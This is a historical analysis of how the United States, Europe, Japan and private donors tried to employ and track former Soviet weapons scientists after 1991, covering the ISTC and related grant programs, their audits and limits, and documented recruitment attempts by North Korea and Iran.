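# Tracking and redirecting former Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

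## The Soviet weapons workforce after 1991 and the programs set up to employ it

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 and left behind a very large workforce that knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that deliver them. Most of these people lived in Russia, whose new government could not afford to keep them all employed. Western governments feared a "brain drain" of experts or their knowledge to states trying to build such weapons. From 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and private donors paid for civilian research in the former Soviet states, partly to give weapons experts other work, which officials called redirection, and partly to keep track of them. Governments that agreed to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) would face a related problem, because a covert AI project would also need experts.

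### The weapons complex

Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom) inherited most of the nuclear complex. Its core lay in ten "closed cities", towns built around a weapons facility that outsiders could enter only with a permit. Two of them, Arzamas-16 (today Sarov) and Chelyabinsk-70 (today Snezhinsk), housed the institutes that designed warheads. Plants in the other eight assembled warheads or made plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that sustain a nuclear explosion. Bukharin (1999) estimated in *Stewards and Custodians* that the nuclear facilities in these cities employed about 130,000 people, some 75,000 of them in the defense program. The cities had about 732,000 residents in total, according to PBS Frontline's *Structure of Nuclear Facilities in Russia*.

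Soviet planners had built the closed cities far from major towns, left them off maps and given each the name of a regional center plus a postal code. Residents needed official permission to leave. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) reports that in return they had higher pay, usually free housing, and shops with a far better selection than those in the rest of the country, and that the institutes could recruit top graduates from the best universities. The missile enterprises offered similar benefits with fewer restrictions, because most stood in or near open cities. These enterprises included the Yuzhmash works in Ukraine and the Makeyev Design Bureau in Miass, some of whose engineers tried to fly to North Korea in 1992.

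The biological program had to stay hidden because the Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organization. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Tucker, 1999) gives a total of about 70,000 scientists and technicians, citing Kenneth Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992. Biopreparat employed some 40,000 of them, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. The military had another 15,000 at five institutes, and the Ministry of Agriculture had about 10,000 working on weapons against crops and livestock. Alibek's statement to Congress, *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), gives a lower figure for Biopreparat of roughly 32,000 employees at 40 facilities. Both figures come from Alibek, so they are better treated as order-of-magnitude estimates than as exact counts.

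The Soviet Union had separate institutes for chemical weapons. The main one was the State Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology in Moscow, whose chemists developed the novichok nerve agents.

Estimates from the early 1990s of how many of these people could have helped a foreign weapons program range from about a thousand to about a million, mostly because officials were counting different things. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the Senate in January 1992 that nearly a million former Soviet citizens were involved in producing nuclear weapons, but that only one or two thousand had the skills to design them. Kosminsky (1992), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, reports that testimony and adds an academic estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 people with experience in plutonium production or uranium enrichment. These people arguably mattered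 as much as the designers, since a state without fissile material has little use for a warhead design. The British government's figures, in Hansard (1992), were 10,000 to 15,000 scientists with some knowledge of nuclear weapons production and 2,000 to 3,000 with access to the most sensitive information.

*An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), a review by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, gives the estimate closest to a working definition for the later programs. It reports that between 10,000 and 20,000 people in Russia, including engineers and technicians as well as scientists, had been at the center of work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that another 40,000 to 50,000 had knowledge that could interest a hostile state. The numbers came from the executive director of the center, which existed to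 employ these people, but they are compatible with the nuclear figures from London and Washington. They imply a problem of manageable size, with a few thousand people holding the most dangerous knowledge and tens of thousands more holding useful pieces of it.

### The collapse in funding and pay

Research budgets had begun to shrink in the mid-1980s, and after 1991 they collapsed. Russia planned to halve weapons procurement in 1992, and US intelligence officials expected military research spending to drop by about 30 percent. The National Research Council found that by the mid-1990s many institutes were receiving only 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets, and salaries went unpaid for months. Arzamas-16 reported that its state budget had fallen to about a quarter of its pre-1991 level.

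The accounts of the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St. Petersburg, give some idea of how this affected research. In 1991 the institute spent 25 percent of its money on salaries and 40 to 50 percent on research and equipment. In 1995 it spent 65 percent on salaries, 25 percent on utilities and other infrastructure, and only 5 to 7 percent on research and equipment. People still had jobs, but many had little work to do. The director put the whole budget at about 5 percent of its 1991 value in real terms, though the council's reviewers could not tell how he had calculated that.

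Pay is harder to judge because the ruble was collapsing. In early 1992 nuclear scientists earned an average of 1,400 rubles a month, which Stars and Stripes (1992) described as about 50 percent above the average Russian wage. A pound of meat cost 20 rubles. At Chelyabinsk-70 the top salary was about 1,500 rubles, or less than $15 at the tourist exchange rate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*. The dollar figure makes the scientists look poorer than they were, since they still earned more than the average Russian, but a foreign recruiter would have had that figure in mind. A few years later, a mid-level researcher's pay was usually estimated at $100 a month, though it did not always arrive.

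Many scientists responded by leaving science. Russia's institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 and between 650,000 and 750,000 in 1994. Very few of those who left went abroad. Emigration from the science sector ran at slightly over 2,000 people a year from 1990 through 1993, and institute directors told the National Research Council that many of their best people had moved into commercial jobs in Russia. The weapons institutes shrank less than the rest. Arzamas-16 shrank from about 25,000 staff in the 1980s to 20,000, though the biological center at Obolensk lost more than half its people between 1990 and 1996. Most of the nuclear experts were still where the state could watch them, but their growing desperation added to the risk of proliferation.

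### What officials feared

In February 1992 the US secretary of state, James Baker, visited Chelyabinsk-70, which had never before admitted an American. He told about 100 of its scientists that "outlaw regimes and terrorists may try to exploit your situation" and promised help. He had Libya and Iran in mind. Other officials and analysts of the time added Iraq, North Korea and Syria.

The hosts were less alarmed. Vladislav Nikitin, the institute's deputy director, told reporters that nobody had left and that he knew of no job offers from abroad. He suggested that talk of a brain drain was giving people the idea. Yevgeny Avrorin, the scientific director, wanted money for work and rejected the idea of paying scientists to do nothing. The programs that followed took the same approach and paid for projects.

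Some of the alarm was also self-interested. Kosminsky thought the danger was real but accused Viktor Mikhailov, a senior Russian atomic energy official, of stoking Western fears to win control of American aid for his ministry. A year after Baker's visit, the evidence was still thin. James Woolsey, Gates's successor at the CIA, told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1993) that better-paid work abroad might tempt many of the tens of thousands of scientists from sensitive weapons programs, and that border authorities could monitor only the most critical of them. He also said the agency did not believe anyone had sold or transferred nuclear weapon designs to a foreign state.

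Officials disagreed about which experts were the most dangerous. Gates had singled out "bioweaponeers" because, he said, their skills had no civilian counterpart. The Office of Technology Assessment (1994), in *Blocking Access to Nuclear Weapons, Materials, and Expertise*, a study for Congress, argued that nuclear and missile specialists were the greater worry because they, unlike chemists and biologists, had no comparable civilian work to move into. Early funding favored nuclear and missile specialists.

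### The programs

The Nunn-Lugar program, the first of these efforts, began after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, when Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million destroying Soviet weapons, transporting and storing them safely, and setting up safeguards against their spread. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* quotes Nunn's warning of a possible "greatest proliferation" in history of weapons, materials and "scientific know-how". The program, later named Cooperative Threat Reduction, dealt mainly with hardware, but it supplied the first American money for the science centers.

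The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow became the main program for weapons scientists. Germany proposed an international fund for them in 1991, and in February 1992 Germany, the United States and Russia jointly proposed a center. The European Community then took Germany's place, and Japan joined. Physics Today (1992) reported that by June the United States and the Community had each pledged $25 million. The four parties signed the founding agreement in Moscow on November 27, 1992. The agreement made the ISTC an intergovernmental body, gave its staff diplomatic immunities and its grants tax exemptions, and let each funder choose which projects to support instead of paying into a common pool.

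Russia's parliament, the Supreme Soviet, then spent months considering ratification in as many as five committees. Opponents said that diplomatic status would give foreign staff a license to spy, that the auditing rules would open sensitive sites to foreigners, and that the agreement protected Russian intellectual property poorly. The government eventually reached a deal with the parliament, promising to consult it before changing the center's statute, which set out the center's detailed rules. But President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993, before it had ratified the agreement. In December, the four parties used a protocol to apply the agreement provisionally. The center opened on March 2, 1994, more than two years after Baker's visit, when the worst of the early panic had passed.

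The agreement's first aim was to give weapons scientists a chance to redirect their talents to civilian work. Its secondary aims were to support basic research and the transition to a market economy. The National Research Council reports that 63 percent of the experts on ISTC projects in 1995 had a background in nuclear weapons, 16 percent in missiles, 4 percent in biological weapons and 3 percent in chemical weapons. The biological share was very small for a program of perhaps 70,000 people.

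In 1993, Ukraine signed a separate agreement with the United States, Canada and Sweden to create the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU). The center, based in Kyiv, followed the same model and began operating in 1995.

The US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), begun in 1994 under another name, paired former Soviet institutes with American national laboratories and companies. The department wanted projects that could eventually pay for themselves, so each was supposed to end with a commercial partner taking over from the government.

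In 1998 the department and Minatom launched the Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI), which focused instead on the closed cities themselves. It aimed to create civilian jobs there through foreign investment and the conversion of weapons plants. NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* explains that these jobs were meant to let Russia shrink its weapons complex faster without leaving nuclear specialists unemployed.

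The remaining two programs served scientists in general. The financier George Soros founded the International Science Foundation (ISF) in 1992 to support basic research through the crisis. It gave small emergency grants at first, then longer ones to research teams, and stopped making grants in 1996. By then the US National Science Foundation had created the Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF), with Defense Department money and a grant from Soros, to fund joint work by American and former Soviet scientists.

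The table's figures for Nunn-Lugar and the ISF come from the National Research Council. The rest come from Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*.

| Program | Start | Founders | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar | 1991 | US Congress | $1.5 billion through fiscal 1996, for all purposes |
| ISF | 1992 | George Soros | Over 25,000 emergency grants of $500; longer grants to some 3,500 teams |
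| ISTC | Signed 1992, opened 1994 | US, European Community, Japan, Russia | 835 projects, $231 million, some 24,000 people by October 1999 |
| STCU | Signed 1993, opened 1995 | US, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine | Over 240 projects, $32 million, over 5,000 people by December 1999 |
| IPP | 1994 | US Energy Department | About $159 million and 6,200 people by early 2000 |
| CRDF | 1995 | US National Science Foundation | $1.8 million in fiscal 1998 |
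| NCI | 1998 | US Energy Department, Minatom | Goal of 30,000 to 50,000 jobs; $7.5 million in fiscal 2000 |

The headcounts include anyone who worked on a project, and most projects also employed people who had never touched a weapon.

### Paying people and dismantling weapons

Programs for people were always a small part of the effort. By spring 1994 the Defense Department had notified Congress of about $946 million in planned Nunn-Lugar spending. The Office of Technology Assessment's budget table shows $385 million of that for eliminating missiles and other strategic arms in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and $35 million, under 4 percent of the total, for the two science centers.

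The programs also differed in who received the money. Congress had asked that Nunn-Lugar projects use American technology and technicians where feasible, so nearly all the funds committed by 1994 went to American suppliers and experts. The science centers paid researchers in the former Soviet states directly and capped overhead for the researchers' institutes at 10 percent. Because Russian salaries were low, a modest budget could support thousands of people.

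Sponsors could verify that missiles had been destroyed more easily than they could verify that scientists had left weapons work. An inspector can count the missiles a crew has cut up, and the destruction is permanent. A physicist on a civilian grant still knows how a warhead works and, as Parrish and Robinson point out, may be working on a weapons program at the same time. The physicist can also pass on that knowledge by fax or telephone, without crossing a border.

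The sponsors accepted this partly because they assumed that the Russian economy would recover within a reasonable time and provide other jobs for these experts. According to Tikhonov, it still could not provide those jobs nearly ten years later.

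## How a science center grant worked and why it was expected to stop proliferation

From about 2002 to October 2004, staff at the weapons institute in Sarov, the former Arzamas-16, worked on ISTC project 2045, a study of small shaped charges for oil wells. A shaped charge is an explosive packed around a metal-lined cavity. The blast squeezes the lining into a fast, narrow jet that can pierce steel. Oil companies use these charges to punch holes through a well's casing into the rock. According to an ISTC review (2012) of 17 oil and gas projects, the United States paid the full $198,010. The foreign collaborators were Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Dynamit Nobel, a German explosives maker.

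Project 2045 was smaller than most, but its team had to follow the same rules as the others. In *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, an article arguing for the center's continued funding, Alessi and Lehman (1998) put the average project at roughly $320,000 and 30 months.

### From proposal to contract

The center's governing board adopted the grant rules in March 1994, and the National Research Council's *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reproduces them. Anyone could submit a proposal, but in practice scientists applied through their institutes, and a lead institute often brought in several others. In the proposal, applicants had to name the project manager and participants, describe the work and its expected results, and list the costs of salaries, equipment, materials and travel separately. They also had to guarantee that sponsors could monitor and audit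 the work.

Applicants listed each scientist's specialty and experience, and their own government certified that the senior weapons scientists on the list knew enough to pose a proliferation risk. The US State Department, which ran the American side of the program, had no independent way to check this, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit office of the US Congress. The center was still collecting such declarations decades later. ISTC's *User Manual* (2020) told applicants to separate weapons specialists from other scientists and support staff, and to give each specialist a code for missile, chemical, biological, nuclear or other expertise. The summary form in ISTC's *User Manual* (2023) has only a yes-or-no entry for "sensitive knowledge".

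The host government could also veto a project, either by refusing consent or by not answering. If it had not answered after 30 days, the center's executive director informed the board but could not send the proposal on for approval until the government consented. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Defense Ministry never submitted a proposal, so the sponsors could not reach their scientists.

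Each funding party then ran its own review. The United States reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments checked for conflicts with US policy, and scientists, many of them from the national laboratories, judged the research and the share of weapons experts on the team. Another interagency group looked for military uses. It rejected a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. The group also had to consider whether a grant might sustain a weapons institute that would otherwise have cut back its research for lack of money.

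The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) gives the American minimum for weapons experts as 60 percent of a project's personnel. By 2001 reviewers wanted at least half, and they made exceptions when another party shared the cost. Proposals that met the criteria often went unfunded. Before the Moscow center's board met in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 qualified, and funded 31. Reviewers sometimes favored a scientifically weaker project because they worried about the institute proposing it.

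After the board approved a project, the center and the institute signed a binding agreement. Funders could insist on an American collaborator, extra oversight or more travel to the West. If the team broke the terms, the center could demand all its money and equipment back. Under the agreement, the institute normally kept the worldwide rights to the results, the funder got an exclusive commercial license for its own territory, and the inventors received at least 15 percent of any royalties. These terms partly addressed the complaint in Russia's parliament that the center would protect Russian intellectual property poorly.

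### Pay, timesheets and audits

The center paid scientists each quarter, directly into their personal bank accounts, after its staff had checked the project's financial report. In 2001 a senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day. At the top rate, project 2045's whole budget would have paid for about 9,000 working days, or some 20 people full time for two years, with nothing left for equipment or overhead.

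The center was legally exempt from taxes in Russia, and its rules barred institutes from charging income tax, value-added tax or customs duties to a grant. Together with the cap on overhead, this meant that most of the money reached the researchers. Alessi and Lehman point out that Russia also contributed by covering the scientists' housing and health benefits and the upkeep of their institutes.

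Scientists recorded their hours on timesheets, up to 220 days a year. At least once per project, specialists from the center spent a day at the institute, where they interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with financial reports and looked at prototypes or test results. They also had informal contact with the team about once a week, when scientists came in to order equipment, arrange travel or hand over reports. Most of these specialists were Russians and Ukrainians, and the State Department said the majority had once been weapons scientists.

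As a further check, the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which normally audits the Pentagon's suppliers, carried out 84 audits for the State Department in 1999 and 2000. Technical experts joined 44 of them and read laboratory logbooks to judge whether the results matched the hours claimed. Most of the problems were small. A scientist in Ukraine had charged time to a project while he was in the hospital, and paid the money back. Others had copied the budgeted hours onto their timesheets instead of recording the real ones, though the auditors thought many of them had worked more than they claimed. But after some scientists on two projects at a Russian institute could not show that they had worked the hours they charged, the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute had resolved the matter. GAO also examined 35 projects and found that the centers were following their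 monitoring procedures.

The bigger weakness was the monitors' limited access. Each agreement listed the rooms, equipment, documents and people that belonged to the project, and the institute could close off everything else. Visitors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, which American officials said gave teams time to hide any shortcomings. The center could not ask what scientists did when they were not working on the project, and the agreement did not stop Russian scientists from continuing to work on Russia's nuclear weapons. This left a large gap because most participants worked part-time. In 2000, 75 percent of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or less, and only about 200 out of some 6,500 worked 200 days or more.

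A project ended with a final technical report. The panel that reviewed project 2045 in 2012 thought the team had done a lot of work for the money and had put its weapons knowledge to good use. It also complained that nobody had tested the charges in real rock, that the report did not make clear which explosive the team had used, and that the work had led to no patents and no industrial partner. It gave the project a B on a scale from A to C. The panel was much easier to satisfy on nonproliferation, and judged that every project in the group had met that goal because people with weapons experience had worked on oil and gas problems. This shows that the center had reached its intended recipients, but not that any of them had become less likely to sell what they knew.

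### The theory behind the grants

The simplest argument for the grants was about money. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the center was making scientists less likely to "want or need" to sell their expertise to hostile countries. Alessi and Lehman described the center as a "safety valve" for people who would rather stay at home, and admitted that "some people have their price". At $22 a day, the center could not outbid a government that badly wanted a warhead designer, but it could help with scientists who might sell their expertise cheaply because they were poor.

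The council also thought morale mattered. Many scientists felt that nobody valued their work anymore, and recognition from abroad could make them less open to a foreign government's offer.

Grants also took up working time. In 1996 the council estimated that they covered about half of the average participant's time. At Arzamas-16, some 50 projects supported about 1,200 scientists on that basis. GAO's figures for 2000 suggest a lower share. Keeping scientists busy looks like the weakest part of the theory, because a scientist can give useful advice in an afternoon, and even a full-time grant leaves weekends and holidays free. The council still defended part-time support, saying it encouraged openness and foreign collaboration.

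Such contacts could also give scientists a reputation to protect, since they went to conferences, hosted foreign colleagues and hoped for another grant. Under American policy, reviewers could turn down proposals from institutes that worked with Iranian scientists in sensitive areas. A scientist's side deal with Iran could therefore make the whole institute lose its American funding, which gave directors and colleagues a reason to discourage it.

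Finally, the grants helped sponsors keep track of weapons scientists. Applications listed each scientist's name, specialty and workplace, and the projects gave sponsors a reason to visit. The State Department told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that grants to former biological weapons scientists had increased American access, and visitors learned a good deal inside the institutes. But sponsors could follow only the people they paid. By the end of 2000, American projects had employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists. GAO estimated that this was 12 to 32 percent of the total, a wide range because estimates of the total ran from 30,000 to 75,000.

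### Barriers other than money

The income argument treats proliferation as a market. Thousands of impoverished experts have knowledge to sell and a few governments want to buy it, so sales should follow unless someone makes the experts less poor. *Diversion of Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical Weapons Expertise* (Parachini, Mosher and colleagues, 2005), a briefing from the American research institute RAND, argued that this model is too simple because it leaves out the barriers and disincentives that had kept the actual number of cases low. Plausible examples are patriotism, fear of prison, a family's reluctance to move to Pyongyang, and the difficulty of finding a buyer without alerting the security services.

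If they are right, the small number of known cases is poor evidence of whether the grants worked. The timing somewhat supports their view. In early 1993, the CIA still believed that nobody had sold a warhead design abroad, and the ISTC had not yet funded any projects. This is only suggestive, because the agency could easily have missed a private deal, but something other than ISTC money was probably holding most people back.

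The criticism does less to weaken the rest of the theory. Even if the extra income made little difference, a grant could add to the existing barriers to proliferation by giving a scientist a reputation to protect and a sponsor who might notice an absence.

Parachini and colleagues also thought the threat extended beyond scientists to highly skilled technicians, retirees, and key administrative and support staff with access to sensitive information. A machinist may know how to make a part that its designer could not, and a clerk may know where the designs are kept. This view conflicted with the approach of the centers' American funders, who had deliberately favored senior scientists as the greater danger. Projects did employ technicians, but having more of them on a team made American funding less likely. Retirees were even harder to reach, because applications normally went through an institute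 and they no longer worked at one.

### Reducing the flow and preventing any leak

A made-up example shows what a successful program could achieve. Suppose 10,000 experts each have a 0.1 percent chance of selling their knowledge over some period, and each decides independently. On average, 10 will sell. If grants halve each expert's chance, to 0.05 percent, the average falls to 5, which most people would call a success.

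Halving each person's chance of selling, *p*, hardly changes the chance of at least one sale, which falls from 99.995 percent to 99.3 percent. The chance that nobody sells is (1 − *p*) raised to the power of 10,000, and the chance of at least one sale is 1 minus that. The last two rows of the table show how far *p* would have to fall to make a real difference.

| Each expert's chance of selling (illustrative) | Expected sales | Chance of at least one sale |
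|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.007% | 0.7 | about 50% |
| 0.0005% | 0.05 | about 5% |

For a 50 percent chance of no sale, the program would have to cut each person's chance of making one by a factor of about 14. Lowering the risk of any sale to 5 percent would require a factor of about 200, which is a large reduction to expect from a part-time research grant.

The assumption of independence matters because experts sometimes move in groups, as the missile engineers from Miass tried to do in 1992. If sales come in clusters, the same average number of sellers means a lower chance that any sale happens, but a worse outcome if one does. Nobody knew the real probabilities. In later testimony to Congress, also titled *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, GAO explained that the United States had trouble demonstrating results because Russia restricted access to sites and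 because it was inherently hard to tell how aid affected scientists' motives.

The benefit of having fewer scientists sell weapons expertise depends on what the buyer lacks. A country starting from very little needs many kinds of specialist, including people who can work out why a test failed, so having 5 sellers instead of 10 could slow it down considerably. The same reduction would help less against a country missing only one piece of expertise, because it needs only one seller.

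The National Research Council warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do damage without emigrating. Fuchs was a physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The council concluded that the ISTC could not by itself prevent determined espionage, but that reducing the incentives to sell secrets was a realistic goal. Reducing those incentives would have made little difference to Fuchs, who already had a salary, absorbing work and distinguished colleagues, and spied out of political conviction.

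## Recorded attempts to recruit former Soviet weapons experts

North Korea and Iran both tried to hire former Soviet weapons experts in the 1990s, and both probably hired some. The evidence ranges from police action at a Moscow airport to secondhand rumor. The largest known attempt came before the ISTC had made any grants.

### The missile engineers from Miass

The Makeyev Design Bureau in Miass, a city in the southern Urals, designed missiles for Soviet submarines. North Korea reached its engineers through Anatoly Rubtsov, a physicist who had worked at a secret missile facility in southern Russia. *How North Korea Built a Nuclear Arsenal* (Shuster, 2018), an investigation for Time magazine, traces the plan to a conference in Beijing in April 1991. Rubtsov said in later interviews that a group of North Koreans approached him there and invited him to set up a research institute in their country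 and staff it with Russians.

Rubtsov began recruiting in Miass in February 1992. He claimed to have Moscow's authorization and asked local officials whether their employees might like to work in China or North Korea. The bureau was short of money, and the engineers were interested. Ten of them flew to North Korea in August to check that the jobs were real. A Russian security official described the approach and the trip to the Itar-Tass news agency, and The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure* (1993) relies on that account. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* also relies on Itar-Tass for the trip, so it does not independently confirm the newspaper's report.

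CNS puts the pay at $1,500 to $4,000 a month. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, a reprinted Washington Post story, puts it at $1,200, which was 200 times what some of the engineers earned at home. The North Koreans picked people from across the production line, from fuel specialists to the engineers who designed the nose cone, apparently to assemble a complete team.

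According to CNS, Russian police stopped 32 engineers at Sheremetyevo airport on October 15, 1992, as they prepared to fly to North Korea, and stopped a second group on November 5, bringing the total to 64. The total comes from a South Korean radio report. Shuster reports that about 60 people were stopped on October 15, and IOL gives a figure of more than 60, including family members. Two separate groups would explain why some accounts give 32 and others about 60.

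Police stopped the first group of engineers seven months before Makeyev and its American partners signed a joint venture agreement in May 1993, so the venture's later failure cannot explain why the engineers turned to North Korea. IOL also dates the arrests to the summer of 1993, which wrongly suggests that they turned to North Korea after the deal failed. The venture was meant to convert Makeyev's submarine missiles into satellite launchers, and it collapsed over arms control rules.

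The authorities held the engineers at a rest house near Moscow for two months and then sent them back to Miass. Georgy Kunadze, then a deputy foreign minister, told Shuster that scientists who went to North Korea were breaking no Russian law and that "all we could do was reason with them". In early 1993 he threatened to suspend diplomatic relations unless North Korea stopped recruiting, and received what he later called "mild assurances". Russia also expelled a North Korean major general, officially an embassy counselor, for organizing the operation. The recruitment itself is well documented through the police action, the expulsion and statements by named officials.

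The evidence that nuclear physicists made similar attempts is much weaker. Relying mainly on South Korean media, CNS lists 36 physicists stopped at Khabarovsk airport in August 1992 and another ten stopped in October. It treats them as a separate group from the missile engineers, but notes that Khabarovsk reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea. The Independent called the Miass engineers "nuclear weapons specialists", so some of these stories may be garbled accounts of the Miass attempt. Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, wrote in their introduction to Tikhonov's 2001 study that Miass was still the only known attempt by a large group of missile experts to leave, and that there was no concrete evidence of other emigration.

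### Later evidence on missile experts

Some Makeyev engineers probably reached North Korea anyway. American and South Korean intelligence officials told the Washington Post that they had, and that technical drawings had gone to Pyongyang too. Yuri Solomonov, a prominent Russian missile designer with no obvious reason to invent the claim, told a state newspaper in 2017 that Russian scientists "took the bait" and worked on the North Korean program in the 1990s.

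North Korea's missiles offer some evidence that former Soviet experts helped the program. In June 2016 North Korea successfully tested the Hwasong-10, which appears to share its engine and many other features with the R-27, a Makeyev submarine missile. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *What Is North Korea Capable Of?* (2009) had already concluded that a Makeyev team helped copy the R-27, citing the airport arrests and leaked sightings of the copy. The arrests are weak evidence for this, because the people arrested did not reach North Korea. Schiller's *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* (2019) relied more on engineering evidence from launches, images and design choices, and found that Russian engineers appeared to have supported the program directly. However, a matching engine could have come from a visiting engineer, a stolen blueprint or a sale that Moscow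 had approved.

The last possibility, a government sale, matters because grants to scientists could not have prevented it. Lewis (2010) recounts a theory by the missile analyst Robert Schmucker that North Korea had done little of the important work itself and that Russia was using the country to find new customers while hiding its own role as the seller. US government analysts were skeptical, and one senior CIA official warned against underrating North Korea's own engineers. According to a leaked Russian General Staff memorandum summarized by CNS, 160 Russian "scholars" had helped the missile and nuclear programs since the mid-1980s. In a history of the missile program, Bermudez rejects claims that the Soviets helped with North Korea's first ballistic missile, a copy of the Scud. His account and the memorandum overlap only partly in time, so the memorandum could be right about the later years.

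In Ukraine's best-documented case, the authorities arrested two North Koreans in 2011 who were trying to buy plans from Yuzhmash, and both received eight-year sentences for espionage. In 2017 Michael Elleman, a former UN weapons inspector, suggested that North Korea's newest engines had come from old Soviet stock, possibly from Yuzhmash. Pollack replied in *How North Korea makes its missiles* that this analysis contained crucial mistakes.

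The evidence on Ukrainian engineers is thinner. A union organizer at Yuzhmash told Shuster that workers had taken jobs in North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. One rocket scientist agreed to talk about his work in Pyongyang, then backed out. Parrish and Robinson cite Chinese sources who claimed that Ukrainian experts had helped on site with a North Korean launch in August 1998. A UN panel later asked Russia to name any weapons scientists who had passed through on their way to Pyongyang, but Russia did not answer.

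Parrish and Robinson report a firmer case from Iran. In July 1998 Russia's Federal Security Service admitted that two companies specializing in air-defense missiles had sent employees to work there, using falsified documents to get around travel restrictions. The admission was embarrassing, which makes it more believable. The case also shows a weakness in the grant programs, which relied on institutes to discourage side deals, because here the employers were making the deals themselves.

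In 1994 and 1995, Iraqi agents also negotiated for missile technology with Yuzhmash and two Russian companies, Energomash and the Mars Rotor Plant. Someone exported strategic missile gyroscopes, which help guide a missile in flight, from Russia to Iraq in 1995, and Russia prosecuted no one. This is good evidence that Iraq sought Soviet missile technology, but it does not show that Soviet-trained engineers worked in Iraqi workshops.

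### Biological and chemical weapons experts

Igor Domaradskij, who had helped run the biological weapons center at Obolensk, wrote in his 1995 memoir that he had approached potential employers himself. Jonathan Tucker's article in Issues in Science and Technology summarizes the account. In March 1992, desperate for work, Domaradskij offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. In May 1993 he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia, but neither the embassy nor the president replied.

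The offer to China is credible because people seldom invent stories like this about themselves. *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (Shalkovskyi, 2002), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, also reports an offer to the North Korean embassy, which Tucker does not mention. The thesis reports that Russian law enforcement learned of the offers only in 1996. If so, a senior weapons scientist had published a book about approaching a foreign embassy in the capital before the police found out.

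Iran was more interested than China in recruiting former Soviet weapons experts. Tucker cites a 1998 New York Times investigation that found Iran had offered biological weapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova as much as $5,000 a month. Iranian delegations usually asked about scientific exchanges or business, but two Russian scientists said the Iranians had explicitly invited them to help develop biological weapons. The visitors were especially interested in genetic engineering and in microbes that destroy crops. Most of the scientists refused, but those the newspaper interviewed said at least five colleagues had gone to Iran.

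The number five comes from scientists who knew the recruits, so it is more reliable than rumor, but they could count only the departures they had heard about. Valery Lipkin, deputy director of a Moscow institute that turned down an Iranian proposal in 1997, could not rule out that some of his staff had accepted. According to Shalkovskyi, the institute lost 15 percent of its researchers that year. An Iranian opposition group also claimed that Iran had recruited several Russians, some on one-year contracts. Its claim deserves less weight because the group wanted to discredit the Iranian government.

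Many more biologists went to the West. Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, estimated that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, though nobody knew how many had gone to countries trying to build biological weapons. Shalkovskyi's thesis attributes a figure of 3,000 to Weber, but this is probably an error. It would be a third of Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers. If scientists kept leaving Russia at the rate of the early 1990s, it would also be more than a third of all those who emigrated over the four years in question. Shalkovskyi's own estimate elsewhere in the thesis, at least a few hundred chemical and biological weapons scientists, fits the figure of 300 much better.

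For chemical weapons, Syria was the main suspected customer. In 1992 Russia and Syria agreed to create an environmental center that would also study defenses against chemical weapons, and three of the Russians there had reportedly worked on novichok agents. The reports do not establish that these scientists gave weapons advice, though a state-approved center would have been a convenient cover for it. In 1995 the Federal Security Service charged Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former general in Russia's chemical defense troops, with shipping 800 kilograms of chemical weapons ingredients to Syrian buyers. The authorities later dropped the charges.

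Shalkovskyi concluded that chemical and biological brain drain had happened only "to a very limited degree", and that Iran and Syria were the only hostile states to benefit. This is a reasonable reading of the published cases but not an independent check on them, because the thesis draws on open literature, including the same newspaper investigation that Tucker used. Shalkovskyi also reasoned that other countries got little help, since they made no major advances in the 1990s, but a country hiding its recruits would presumably hide its advances too.

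### Brain drain through training

A weapons expert could also pass on knowledge without leaving the country, by teaching foreign students. Parrish and Robinson call this "brain drain through training". Students from a country that wants missiles take courses at a Russian technical university and return home with the skills. The professor never applies for a visa or meets a recruiter, and may regard the work as ordinary teaching. A single course can train a whole group of engineers.

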